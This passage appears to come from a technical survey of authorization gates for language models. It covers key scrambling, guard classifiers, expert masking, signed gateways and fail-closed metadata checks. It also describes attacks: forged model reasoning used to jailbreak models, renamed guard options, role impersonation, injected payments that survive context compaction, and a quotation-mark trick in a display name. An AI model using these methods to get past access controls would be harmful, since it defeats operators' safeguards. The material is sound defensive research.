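| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Apart from Qwen's, these rates are low for a gate that reads the attacker's text. Without any attack, Qwen answered about one in fifteen questions from users with no permission at all, and the worst attack raised that to one in eleven. Most of the failures therefore came from Qwen's own mistakes in applying the rule.

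Li and colleagues used a crude test to score attacks. They trained models to begin every refusal with "Sorry" and counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't contain that word. A refusal worded differently would count as a successful attack, and a response that said "Sorry" and then gave the forbidden answer would count as a refusal.

The automated attack was also a weak test, because it did far worse than plain questions against SudoLM, an earlier method that puts permission labels in the prompt. On Qwen, plain questions from users with the wrong label succeeded every time, while the automated attack succeeded 6.39% of the time. Its results are therefore little evidence of what a capable attacker could achieve.

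Li and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning steps control the answer. They took requests that the model would normally answer and inserted a false conclusion into the reasoning, such as a mismatch where the labels matched. The rejection rate rose from 0% to 100%. The answer therefore depends on the reasoning, as they intended, but this also makes the gate only as reliable as text the model generates after reading the request. Their interventions turned permission into denial, so a separate test is needed for the reverse, which is what an attacker would want.

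### Scrambling without the right key

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) describes a method that makes a model's internal state unreadable unless the request comes with the right key. Software scrambles the final vector for each token just before the output layer, which turns that vector into scores for the next token. It reorders the numbers in the vector, flips some of their signs and reflects the vector across three planes.

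For example, reordering the vector (2, −1, 5) could give (5, 2, −1), and flipping the first and last signs then gives (−5, 2, 1). The output layer was trained on vectors with each number in its original place, so the scores it computes from the scrambled vector are useless. Software with the right key can reverse the steps and recover the original exactly. The steps depend on a secret held by the server and a random number that changes with each request. Khan's formulas give the reversal for an authorized request but do not show where the forward scrambling of that request takes place.

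Without a key, scores for summarization and arithmetic fell to zero on both models tested. Perplexity rose from about 31 to 1.25 million on Llama 3.2 3B and from about 30 to 988,000 on Qwen2.5 1.5B. These figures come from 20 examples per benchmark. In normal service, the server responds to a denied request with a fixed block marker, without generating anything. Ordinary code enforces the denial, and the scrambling is a second barrier.

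Khan also tested keys for the wrong role in a system with separate keys for general, coding and mathematical work. The right key unlocked useful answers for 91% to 96% of prompts, and a key for another role did so for at most 10%. That is useful for separating product tiers, but a leakage rate of up to 10% is too high if one of the roles covers dangerous work.

Whether wording can defeat this gate depends on where the key comes from. In one arrangement, which Khan recommends, the operator's service supplies the role and the user's text plays no part. In the other, the user puts the key in the prompt and the software searches for it. Persuasive wording still cannot replace an exact match, but anyone who sees the key can use it, like a password. The paper tests missing and mismatched keys but no adversarial prompts, and Khan acknowledges the need for dedicated red-teaming (deliberate attempts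 to break the system). The scrambling also slowed generation by about 40%.

### Small models as guards

Another option is to have a second model read the request and decide. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *One Word Opens the Gate*, studied small models built for such decisions. A program gives the model some text and a question with named, defined options, such as "allow" and "block". The model returns a probability for each option and generates no text. They tested five of these models, with 151 million to 421 million weights, and two ordinary Qwen language models for comparison.

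Azizi and colleagues measured the two kinds of error separately. The wrongly allowed rate is the share of prohibited items that the model lets through, and the wrongly blocked rate is the share of permitted items that it stops. The table gives both as percentages for six of the models on three public datasets: attempts to inject instructions, jailbreaks, and toxic messages.

| Model | Injection: wrongly allowed | Injection: wrongly blocked | Jailbreak: wrongly allowed | Jailbreak: wrongly blocked | Toxic: wrongly allowed | Toxic: wrongly blocked |
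|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | 76.8 | 1.5 | 60.7 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 4.4 |
| LAYA-ML | 63.1 | 38.4 | 91.7 | 35.6 | 9.6 | 96.1 |
| VON | 33.0 | 43.3 | 20.9 | 61.5 | 65.4 | 3.6 |
| RLCD | 45.8 | 10.8 | 57.8 | 1.2 | 65.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 100.0 | 22.0 | 99.3 | 3.3 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7 | 0.0 | 72.7 | 0.7 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

If a model ignored its input, its two error rates would add up to 100. For example, a model that always blocked would wrongly allow 0% and wrongly block 100%. Qwen2.5-1.5B blocks almost everything on injection, so its 0.7% rate of wrongly allowing is not evidence that it can tell which requests to block. RLCD has the lowest total on injection, 56.6, but still allows nearly half of the attempts. Accuracy across the table ranges from 36% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

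These errors occurred without any further attack. To study attacks, Azizi and colleagues built a set of actions proposed by an AI agent, each with a written policy that determined the right answer. One policy blocked any irreversible action that the user had not approved. LAYA-TD at first let through none of the actions this policy prohibited, but it let through 63% after the researchers added six lines of irrelevant server messages to the part of the input that an attacker could write. Larger size seemed to help, since the same lines reversed at most about 10% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct blocks on any policy.

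An attack on the option names was more effective. In some systems, these names come from a configuration file or an outside tool that an attacker may be able to influence. Giving the "allow" option a misleading name, while leaving its definition unchanged, raised the rate of wrongly allowing requests to between 93% and 100% on the four models that take the name as input. Qwen2.5-7B, the most accurate model on these policies, went from about 5% to 100%. The attack had no effect on VON and RLCD because their software gives the model only the definitions, not the names.

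Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not have solved the problem, because after a successful attack the models were about as confident in the wrong answer as they had been in the right one. Reviewing the least certain 10% of normal traffic would have reduced the rate at which the models wrongly allowed requests under attack only from 60% to 54%.

Ordinary code did much better on the agent policies. Once a program had extracted the relevant facts, such as whether the action was reversible and whether the user had approved it, a fixed rule gave the right answer every time. Azizi and colleagues point out that they designed the test to include these facts explicitly. No such rule exists for deciding whether a message is toxic. The study also doesn't show how the much larger filters at commercial laboratories would perform.

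### The policy mask, step by step

The policy mask applies a fixed rule inside the model itself. The resolver first sets τ for the request, and the server applies that value to every token in the request's row of the batch. In each masked layer, the router then scores every expert in both the public and private pools. For an expert e, the mask is

m_e(τ) = 0 if τ = 0 and e is public, or if τ = 1 and e is private,
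m_e(τ) = −∞ otherwise,

where τ is the only input. The layer adds the mask to the router's score z_e and runs the experts with the top k values of z_e + m_e(τ).

Suppose the layer has four public and four private experts, k = 2, and the request is denied, so τ = 0. The attacker has found wording that gives the private experts high scores. The table compares the mask with a softer rule that subtracts 2 from every private score.

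| Expert | Router score | With the mask | With a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Public 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Public 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Public 4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Private 1 | 3.0 | −∞ | 1.0 |
| Private 2 | 2.5 | −∞ | 0.5 |
| Private 3 | 1.1 | −∞ | −0.9 |
| Private 4 | 0.2 | −∞ | −1.8 |
| Experts that run | | Public 1 and Public 2 | Public 1 and Private 1 |

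With the mask, softmax gives the two public experts shares of about 0.57 and 0.43. With the penalty, Private 1 still comes second with a score of 1.0 and supplies about 45% of the layer's output. A penalty above 2.1 would have excluded it for this token, but the attacker could look for wording that produced a wider gap. An operator relying on a finite penalty would need to prove that no input could overcome it.

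The layer must also mask the forbidden experts before it selects the highest scores, so that they never become candidates. If it first chose the two highest scores, it would pick Private 1 and Private 2, and removing them afterwards would leave no experts to run. The permitted pool must also contain at least k experts, or the layer would have to fill the remaining places with experts whose score is −∞.

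Huang and Singh also tested a version with no mask, in which the router chose freely from both pools. It scored 58.7% on ToolFailBench, compared with 50.7% for the public model and 72.0% for the model using only private experts. This kind of router responds to the text and has no information about who sent it. Published attacks on learned routers include *GateBreaker* (2025) and *RouteHijack* (2026).

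Even with the mask in place, an attacker's wording can change which public experts run, which could weaken refusals the public model learned in training. *SEAL* (2026) addresses this risk by placing safety training in shared experts, which some mixture-of-experts models run on every token regardless of the router. Wording cannot bypass those experts, though it can still affect what they compute. Huang and Singh also regard ordinary safety training as necessary for every part of the model a user can reach.

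### Judgments that one bit cannot make

Learned gates can take account of what a request means, which is the case for using them. The hospital engineer has clearance to test her own employer's server. If she asks for help breaking into another hospital's server, τ is still 1, because her account has not changed. A gate that reads the request could detect the different target.

Permissions can also depend on the subject of a question, which account records do not contain. Chain-of-Authorization has to identify the subject of each request, and it did so better than a small separate classifier when there were many subjects. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with 57 subject labels, Qwen answered 56.4% of authorized users' questions correctly with Chain-of-Authorization and 46.3% with the classifier. On WMDP, which has only three labels, the classifier did slightly better.

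An operator can use both kinds of gate, as long as the learned one can only take access away. The combined decision is then

a = τ · g(x),

where g(x) is 1 if the learned gate finds the request acceptable. For a denied user, τ is 0 and so is the product, however persuasive the text. If g wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate requests, authorized users lose those requests, but no denied user gains access through its mistakes.

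Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 work differently because they are themselves the gate between general and vetted users. If a general user's request gets past them, only the model's trained refusals can stop the answer. Under the combined rule, the learned gate's errors would matter only for users who already had authorization. For them τ is 1, so the decision depends only on g(x), and an authorized user with bad intentions can still try to word a request to get past it.

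## Attacks that imitate a privileged role

An attacker can try to get around a restriction by posing as someone whose instructions carry more weight than a user's. This is possible because the server joins the messages from all the chat roles into one sequence. A program called a chat template writes each message between a marker that opens its role and a marker that closes it. It then opens an assistant turn, which the model continues. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces the format to early users who typed the names of two speakers into a prompt to get an answer instead of a continuation. Developers later replaced the typed names with markers that software inserts.

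Role markers are usually reserved tokens that ordinary text should never produce. If an attacker types a marker, the server should encode it as ordinary characters. If the server encodes it as the reserved token instead, it opens a real turn in whatever role the attacker chose. Even a genuine marker works only because the model was trained to recognize it. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an explicit order of authority, called the instruction hierarchy. Developers now rely on such an order, in which system text outranks user text and the model should use tool results as information without following instructions in them.

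In the simplest imitation, a user falsely claims authority by writing that she is an administrator or that her director has approved the request. An attacker can also copy the format of a privileged message, so that part of a user message resembles a system notice, an earlier reply from the assistant or the model's own reasoning. In both cases, the server still labels the text as the user's.

An attack is more serious if it gets text into a field that a trusted component writes. Suppose the hospital's server adds each user's job title to the system message, and users can edit their own job titles. Anything an attacker types there arrives inside genuine system markers. Even a model that respected markers perfectly would obey it, because the markers wrongly label the attacker's text as system text.

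### What models use to recognize a role

Ye and colleagues tested whether models identify a role by its markers or by how the text sounds. They put the same passages of web text inside the markers for each of five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained a probe to predict the role from the model's activations. Because the passages didn't vary between roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool markers. Across four models, the probe assigned a probability of 76% to 88% to the user role and no more than 20% to the tool role, whereas it should have classified the messages as tool output if the models went by markers. One of the four was Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model to which Huang and Singh added private experts.

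The later a token came in the sequence, the less it registered as system text, and inserting system markers made no difference. A copied system marker late in a request may therefore do little for an attacker. The position effect also suggests that a long system message loses authority toward its end.

Imitating the model's own reasoning worked much better. Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. The models complied with at most 4% of the requests when they were sent plainly or with standard jailbreaks. When the user's message also contained made-up reasoning in the model's usual style, the three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%, and the other three with more than 80%. Removing that style while keeping the argument cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones.

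Claiming that an instruction came from the user had a similar effect. The researchers hid one fixed instruction in web pages for an agent to summarize and varied the text around it, sometimes adding such a claim. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the instruction registered least strongly as user text and 70% when it registered most strongly. The probe shows that markers and style shift a model's activations in the same direction. The model may still record the true marker elsewhere, but these results suggest that it makes little use of the marker.

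All of these models predate the current flagships. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) is a more recent comparison of 15 models in eight scenarios, adapted from a study in which researchers attacked live AI agents for two weeks. In several scenarios, an unauthorized person claims to have the owner's approval or poses as the owner. Kodathala ran each scenario five times and counted it as a failure if the model attempted the dangerous action even once. Claude Fable 5 refused in all eight scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in four, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three. With so few scenarios, the exact ranking means little, but an operator can't assume that a recent or expensive model will recognize an impostor.

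### When the prompt contains both the role and the secrets

Some systems depend on the model to respect a role that the operator writes into the prompt. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the operator's software gives the model the user's role, the question and a record that mixes public and confidential facts. The model must decide how much to reveal. In the paper's business dataset, each record has eight layers of increasing sensitivity. An intern may learn only the first, an analyst the first three, a manager the first six and an executive all eight.

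The model reads the whole record, whoever is asking. Srivastav and colleagues argue that it needs the whole record to give partial answers, such as telling an intern that the company was profitable without giving the figures. They trained three models by reinforcement learning, using a language model as a judge. The judge rewarded answers whose level of detail suited the role and penalized every forbidden fact they contained, including paraphrases and approximations. The table compares the trained models with the same models given only written instructions, showing the percentage of answers that leaked at least one forbidden fact.

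| Model | Business, instructions only | Business, trained | Medical, instructions only | Medical, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 46.5 | 6.3 | 58.1 | 9.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.6 | 14.8 | 45.2 | 38.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48.9 | 16.6 | 52.6 | 27.2 |

A stronger model still needed training. GPT-5.1, given only instructions, leaked in 17.9% of business cases and 27.0% of medical cases.

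An appendix reports what happened when users lied about their role. The researchers took 100 questions from interns and added one of five attacks. Three were claims that the user had just been promoted, that the model should answer as if the user had clearance, or that a superior had asked for the information. The fourth told the model to disregard its access rules, and the fifth added fake assistant messages in which the model had already agreed to raise the user's role. The trained Qwen model leaked in 0 to 8 of 100 cases under the three claims and never under the other two attacks. Prompting alone leaked in as many as 73 of 100 cases under the three claims.

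The claims seem to have added little to Qwen's ordinary leakage, which was 6.3% across all roles. But zero leaks in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and the attacks did not adapt to the model's replies. After the same training, Llama and Gemma leaked more under the two direct attacks, which Srivastav and colleagues attribute to differences between the underlying models.

They also exclude attacks on the role itself from their method, and expect another part of the system to authenticate the user and prevent the role from being overwritten. A stricter design would leave the forbidden layers out of the prompt, so that a user could not extract them by claiming a privileged role. But real documents often mix public and confidential facts in one passage, so removing the passage would hide both.

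### Binding each action to a person

Kodathala's gateway identifies the user from a signature instead of the conversation. It runs on a separate machine, and the agent has no credentials to read or change the gateway's rules. When a user sends a message, software on the user's side computes the signature from a secret key, the user and session identifiers, a fingerprint of the message, the time, and a single-use random number. The gateway checks that the message is no more than 300 seconds old, that the signature is correct, and that the random number has not been used before.

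The first verified message ties the session to its sender, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that session. For each tool call, the agent must cite the latest verified message. The gateway looks up who sent it, then checks whether the sender may use the tool and whether the file, web address or recipient is acceptable. An impostor can still claim that the owner approved the action, but the gateway applies the impostor's own permissions.

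The gateway blocked every dangerous call in the test of 15 models, but Kodathala acknowledges that this follows directly from the setup, which identified the caller as a non-owner and reserved the tools for owners. A comparison on nine cases is more informative about the value of checking identity. The full gateway blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the tool and its arguments blocked four. In the other five, the impostor used a tool that the owner also needed, so a rule that ignored identity would have to block both the owner and the impostor or allow both.

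A signature does not stop hostile text that acts with the current user's authority. If the hospital engineer asks her agent to read a web page that contains an instruction to send a file elsewhere, the resulting tool call cites her genuine message. Kodathala's banking tests had this structure. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it did so using rules on the arguments, mainly a list of known payees. The same list blocked a legitimate first payment, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%.

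The gateway controls only the calls that reach it. In tests with two agent programs that still had their built-in tools, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. An operator has to disable such tools or cut off the agent's other network access.

### Assigning authority by channel

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, addresses hostile text in an authorized user's session. The trusted software assigns each input a level according to the channel it came through. In descending order, the channels are the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and the web. A value v derived from several inputs takes the lowest of their levels:

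level(v) = min(level(x₁), …, level(xₙ)).

If authority levels run from 4 for the operator down to 1 for the web, and starting a scan requires level 3, an engineer's own request for a scan meets the threshold. The same request on a web page has level 1, so the scan doesn't start. If the model combines her request with the page's into a new instruction, that instruction also has level 1. An operator can add levels within one person's input, giving pasted text less authority than text the person writes, provided the pasted text arrives separately.

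Ordinary code outside the model enforces these rules. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of inputs and found none in which a lower channel could authorize an action or change the assigned task. A short proof extends this result to longer chains of inputs, assuming that the software labels every channel correctly.

A separate defense protects the text of the answer. The model first rewrites each lower-privilege channel as plain facts, and the software then puts each channel in a labeled block with a random code. An attacker can copy the label's format but cannot guess the code. With both steps, the model resisted 94% of injected instructions, up from 27%, while its success on ordinary tasks fell from 77% to 73%. It resisted 87% when the attacker was another model that revised its attacks.

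The labels alone were weaker. In a small test where the user asked the model to follow a hostile web page, the model still followed the injected instruction in 3 of 12 cases. Even if nobody can forge a label, the model may ignore it. For a restricted skill such as writing exploits, a gate on actions would not be enough, because the answer itself may be dangerous. Shkolnikov's standard setup also has only one channel for user requests, so it would need an identity check to treat two users differently.

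### Summaries in the user's place

Labels are useful only if they stay attached to the right text, and they can become detached in long conversations. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read, the agent's software has a model summarize the earlier part and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In every one, the software inserted the summary as a user message.

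Systems that derive permissions from the user's request are vulnerable when they mistake other text for that request. Progent, for example, has a language model read the latest user message and write a list of permitted tools and arguments, which ordinary code then enforces. Suppose a user asks a banking agent how much he spent in March, and one of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user's question doesn't call for one. But after the conversation is compacted, the summary lists the payment as an unfinished task. Progent then treats the summary as the user's request and permits the transfer.

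Fei and colleagues tested this on banking tasks. The new permissions included the attacker's account in 16 of 30 trials when the summary was in the user position, but did not change in any of 28 trials when the same summary was labeled as a tool result.

Better summaries solve only part of the problem. Two newer OpenAI models flagged an injected instruction as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged an account number that appeared as plain data. In one test, the user gave the landlord's account number, a forged notice gave a different one, and the user later asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while permissions derived from the user's own messages never allowed it.

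A theorem in the paper explains why no amount of careful reading can fix this. Let p_L be the chance that a system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the chance that it accepts one from a forged record. If the system sees only text, with no separate evidence of who wrote it, then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the texts the system receives with legitimate records and with forged ones. It is 0 if the two kinds look exactly alike and 1 if they never do. With a distance of 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of legitimate records must also accept at least 85% of forged ones.

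The proposed gate lets the agent read the summary but derives permissions only from the user's original messages. Trusted software signs each message when it arrives. After compaction, the gate checks each message's signature and a separate signature over the ordered list, then confirms that the list contains as many messages as have been signed so far. These checks detect forged, replayed or reordered messages, and lists that omit a later message such as a cancellation. If any check fails, the agent may not use any tools.

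Fei and colleagues ran eight attacks on 76 conversations each. The attacks echoed, replayed, spliced, reordered or deleted records, tampered with the separators between them, left out a later message, or submitted an outdated part of the list. In all 608 trials, the gate forwarded either exactly the user's messages or nothing. A simpler filter, modeled on one that OpenAI uses in Codex, removes anything marked as a summary. It worked equally well inside a single process but admitted replayed and spliced records from files that the agent could edit.

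The table shows results for 40 banking and other office tasks under attack.

| Source of permissions | What the agent reads | Permissions allow the attacker's action | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as user message | 24 | 7 | 9 |
| Gate | Summary as user message | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary as tool result | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | User's messages only | 2 | 1 | 26 |
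| User's request, no compaction | Full conversation | 8 | 2 | 27 |

The third column stayed above zero with the gate in place because some users had left the recipient open, for instance by asking the agent to pay whatever a document said, and one attack succeeded this way. Fei and colleagues also count anything a user pastes into a message as the user's own words. They tested the gate on replayed conversations and have not yet built it into a working product.

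### Which imitations remain

Plain claims and copied formats cannot change an authorization bit, because the resolver reads account data, not the conversation. They can still influence what the public experts write, and they can expose anything confidential in the prompt. Summaries cannot change the bit either, unless the operator lets the resolver use permissions derived from the conversation.

An attacker can defeat the gate by writing text into a trusted field that the resolver reads. For example, the gateway might copy a user's role from a part of the request that the user's own software can set, or the resolver might grant access based on an editable job title. The attacker can then get τ = 1 without deceiving the model. Signing the metadata afterwards would not help, because the signature would only confirm that the gateway had passed on the false role. The operator has to establish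 who can write each field that the resolver uses.

Attackers can also make false claims to the service that issues identities. An outsider who cannot convince the model that he works for the hospital may convince whoever approves accounts, or he may steal an engineer's key. His requests will then carry a valid identity, and the gate will give him that identity's permissions.

Hostile text in an authorized session can reach the private experts without imitating a privileged role. When the engineer's agent reads a web page, τ is 1 for her request, so the private experts process the page along with her question. Module non-participation still holds, because it restricts only denied requests. An operator could apply Shkolnikov's rule and switch off the private experts whenever the input includes untrusted text. But a security engineer often needs help with such text, including suspicious code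 and attackers' messages, and she would lose the restricted skill for that work.

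## Missing or malformed authorization metadata, and the case for denying by default

The resolver's decision depends on metadata that several other programs handle first. After the hospital engineer logs in, her permission may pass from an identity service to a gateway, then to a queue, and then to the model server. Different teams often write these programs in different languages, and any of the programs can drop the permission or change its format. The resolver must still return 0 or 1. If it returns 1 when it cannot read the permission, an attacker can get authorized by sending a request with missing or malformed metadata, without persuasive wording or a forged role.

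### How services lose or change a permission

Suppose the gateway sends the model server a short record in JSON, a text format for named values:

`{"account": 4471, "allow_private": true}`

An authorization field can be lost before it reaches the model server. A service that copies only a fixed list of fields will drop a new one that another team has added. Web servers can drop fields too. By default, nginx, one of the most widely used, discards any HTTP header (a labeled line sent with a web request) whose name contains an underscore, so a header named `allow_private` would never reach the model server.

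A field can also arrive under another name. Protocol Buffers, Google's format for passing data between services, changes `allow_private` to `allowPrivate` by default when it converts a record to JSON, so a resolver that looks for the original name won't find the field.

Type changes are just as easy to introduce. JSON distinguishes the Boolean value `true` from the text `"true"`, but an HTTP header can carry only text. Some databases store yes and no as 1 and 0. If two services each convert the same record to text, the receiver unpacks it once and finds a single string instead of separate fields.

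Two programs can even read identical data differently. The JSON standard discourages repeated names in a record, but most software accepts them, and some programs keep the first value while others keep the last. Suppose a careless gateway builds the record by pasting in the user's display name, and a denied user changes her name to `Ana", "allow_private": true, "team": "x`. The first quotation mark ends the name early, and the record becomes

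`{"allow_private": false, "name": "Ana", "allow_private": true, "team": "x"}`

An auditing program that keeps the first value records a denial, while a resolver that keeps the last value finds permission.

An attacker may be able to cause a metadata fault by connecting through an old version of the service that never sent the authorization field, or by flooding the policy service until it stops answering in time. Most faults are probably accidents, such as a renamed field or a half-finished software update, and an attacker can exploit those without knowing the cause. If one server in 50 runs an old version that loses the field, and each request goes to a random server, an attacker has about an 87% chance of reaching that server within 100 requests.

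### The strict rule

Huang and Singh allow a request only if the trusted metadata m contains the key `allow_private`, with a value that has Boolean type and equals true:

τ = 1 if `allow_private` ∈ m, type(m[`allow_private`]) = Boolean and m[`allow_private`] = true,
τ = 0 otherwise.

Programmers often write a looser check, such as `if m.get("allow_private")` in Python, which looks up the key and tests whether its value counts as true. Python counts null, zero, empty text and empty lists as false, and nearly everything else as true. The table compares the two rules, and its second column gives what the sending service probably meant.

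| What the resolver receives | Probable meaning | Strict rule | Loose check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No `allow_private` field | Unknown | Deny | Deny |
| `{"allow_private": null}` | Unknown | Deny | Deny |
| `{"allow_private": "true"}` | Allow | Deny | Allow |
| `{"allow_private": "false"}` | Deny | Deny | **Allow** |
| `{"allow_private": 1}` | Allow | Deny | Allow |
| `{"allow_private": [false]}` | Deny | Deny | **Allow** |
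| `{"allow_private": {"value": false}}` | Deny | Deny | **Allow** |
| `{"allowPrivate": true}` | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| `{"allow_private": "{\"value\": false}"}` (serialized JSON) | Deny | Deny | **Allow** |
| `{"allow_private": false}` | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| `{"allow_private": true}` | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The loose check allows the text `"false"` because any non-empty text counts as true. If the gateway sends permissions in an HTTP header, every denied user's permission arrives as `"false"`, and the loose check lets them all in. Authorized users would see nothing wrong, because `"true"` also passes.

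A drawback of the strict rule is that it wrongly denies the three authorized users whose permission arrived as `"true"`, as 1 or under the wrong name. If an operator accepted `"true"` for convenience, someone would then have to decide whether to accept `"TRUE"`, `"yes"` and `"true"` with a space after it, and another service might handle them differently. Where a header has to carry the permission, it is safer for one program to convert a single exact spelling to a Boolean as the request enters the system, and for the resolver to accept only the Boolean.

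Even a check for equality can be too loose. In Python, the number 1 equals `True`, so `m.get("allow_private") == True` accepts it, whereas `is True` accepts only the Boolean. Errors can also let a request through. If the whole record arrives as one string, the lookup raises an error, and surrounding code that catches the error and carries on may then allow the request. Programmers can avoid this by setting τ to 0 before reading anything and changing it to 1 only after every test has succeeded.

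Huang and Singh's stress test included eight scenarios with missing metadata and eight with malformed metadata. The malformed ones covered most of the forms in the table, and no private expert ran in any of the sixteen. This confirms that their resolver follows its rule, but it doesn't show how often or in what ways real services damage permissions, because the researchers chose the inputs.

The strict rule also checks only the form of a value, not who wrote it. With the pasted display name, the resolver would find a Boolean `true` and allow the request. To stop that attack, the gateway has to build its records with software that treats a quotation mark in a name as an ordinary character, and the resolver should reject any record with a repeated key.

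### Permissions and exclusions

A system fails closed if it denies a request when the authorization check is missing, broken or unclear, and fails open if it allows the request. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives the classic argument for failing closed. One of its eight principles for designing protection, fail-safe defaults, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. Saltzer and Schroeder credit E. Glaser with suggesting the idea in 1965.

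A system based on permission denies access unless a listed condition grants it, while one based on exclusion allows access unless a listed condition removes it. Mistakes in the two lists have different effects. Suppose the operator introduces a new type of account for contractors and nobody updates the access rules. Under a list of permissions, a contractor with a legitimate need is refused and complains. Under a list of exclusions, every contractor can use the private experts, and nobody has a reason to report it.

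Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that a mistake in a system of permissions tends to refuse access, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a system of exclusions tends to allow access and may go unnoticed in normal use. As they note elsewhere in the tutorial, normal use usually includes no attempts at improper access, so an operator could run a broken exclusion list for months without an error report. They also expect the designers of any large system to give some objects too little thought, and a default of no access protects those objects too.

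The name of a field can determine whether a system denies or allows access when the field is missing. A basic Boolean field in Protocol Buffers defaults to false if the sender leaves it out. A missing `allow_private` field therefore denies access, while a missing `block_private` field allows it, even though the two designs are equivalent whenever the field is present.

The default also has to hold outside normal operation. Saltzer and Schroeder require a system to check every access, including during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A model server that receives requests before it has loaded its policy data should deny them all. Likewise, it should not reuse a KV cache that has no policy tag.

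Saltzer and Schroeder warn against treating their design principles as absolute rules. A design that violates one should be reviewed carefully, but the violation may turn out not to matter. Their argument for fail-safe defaults also depends on somebody noticing a wrongful refusal, which is less certain with a language model than with a locked file.

### How designs from 2026 write the rule

An AI agent often needs to pass several checks before it may act, and the designer has to decide how to combine them. In Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, each mandatory check, or gate, returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure or ⊥ for an unknown result. With δ for the step that the agent's controller has selected, and G for the gates that apply, the rule is

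Permit = [δ = act] ∧ (g = 1 for every g ∈ G).

Suppose a request for the private experts has to pass three checks: one of the account, one of the approved program, and one that the permission record is current. If the first two pass but the server holding permission records doesn't respond, the results are 1, 1 and ⊥ (no answer), and the system refuses the request no matter how reliable the account is.

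Zabolotnii contrasts this with a weighted risk score, which adds up several warning signals and refuses only if the total reaches a threshold. One vendor's documentation gives an example with three signals and a threshold of 0.6. If the system judges it 85% likely that a message asks for somebody's password, and the other two signals are silent, the score is

0.45 × 0.85 ≈ 0.38,

so the message gets through. A signal that is missing because its detector has crashed would also add nothing to the score, unless the designer had planned for that case.

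To compare the rules, Zabolotnii built 174 cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. With the vendor's weights and threshold, the score admitted 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked. The strict rule, which requires every gate to pass, admitted none of them. Other settings made the score agree with the strict rule on every case. For signals that are either on or off, a short proof shows that this happens only when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, so that any one warning is enough to refuse and good signals can't offset it. With weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the threshold would have to be 0.25 or less.

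The person who designed the gates also wrote the cases that produced the perfect result. An AI model from another company then wrote 124 new cases without seeing the gates or the earlier cases. Both the strict rule and the best version of the score admitted 35 of the 79 harmful changes. After Zabolotnii corrected two errors in the test and set aside faults that the gates were never meant to catch, 16 of 62 still got through. The detectors missed these 16, which included passwords and keys hidden in connection addresses. Refusing on a failed or unknown result cannot help when every detector reports a pass.

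In logic, the formula "every gate passes" is true when there are no gates, and Python's `all([])` likewise returns `True`. If the list of gates fails to load and is left empty, code that seems to fail closed will therefore allow every request. Zabolotnii's contract covers part of this problem by counting an omitted gate as passed only if the policy records why it did not apply. An operator can also require a record from each check before the model runs, so that a skipped check leads to a refusal.

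*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same default to the order of an agent's actions. A staff member signs the start of a list of instructions, and each instruction contains a fingerprint of the next. Ordinary code releases the instructions one at a time and allows a tool call only if it fits the current instruction and the required earlier steps have succeeded. The code denies calls that arrive out of order or with altered arguments.

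Changing any instruction also changes its fingerprint, so damage is easy to detect. A gateway could similarly sign each permission record, and the resolver would treat an altered or unsigned record as a denial. Weng and colleagues report that their system reduced the success rate of attacks to nearly zero on several tests of AI agents, with what they call acceptable usefulness. They exclude agents that freely choose their own tools and steps, since nobody could sign a list of instructions for those agents in advance.

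### Two services that failed open

In 2025, two security researchers found a way around the login checks of many websites built with Next.js, a framework for web applications. *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025), published by Vercel, the company behind Next.js, explains the cause. Next.js lets developers write middleware, code that runs before the server prepares a page, and some developers used it to check whether a visitor had logged in.

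Middleware sometimes has to fetch another page from the same application. That fetch would run the middleware again, which could cause an endless loop. To prevent this, Next.js added an internal header, `x-middleware-subrequest`, to signal that the middleware had already run. When a request had this header, the server skipped the middleware.

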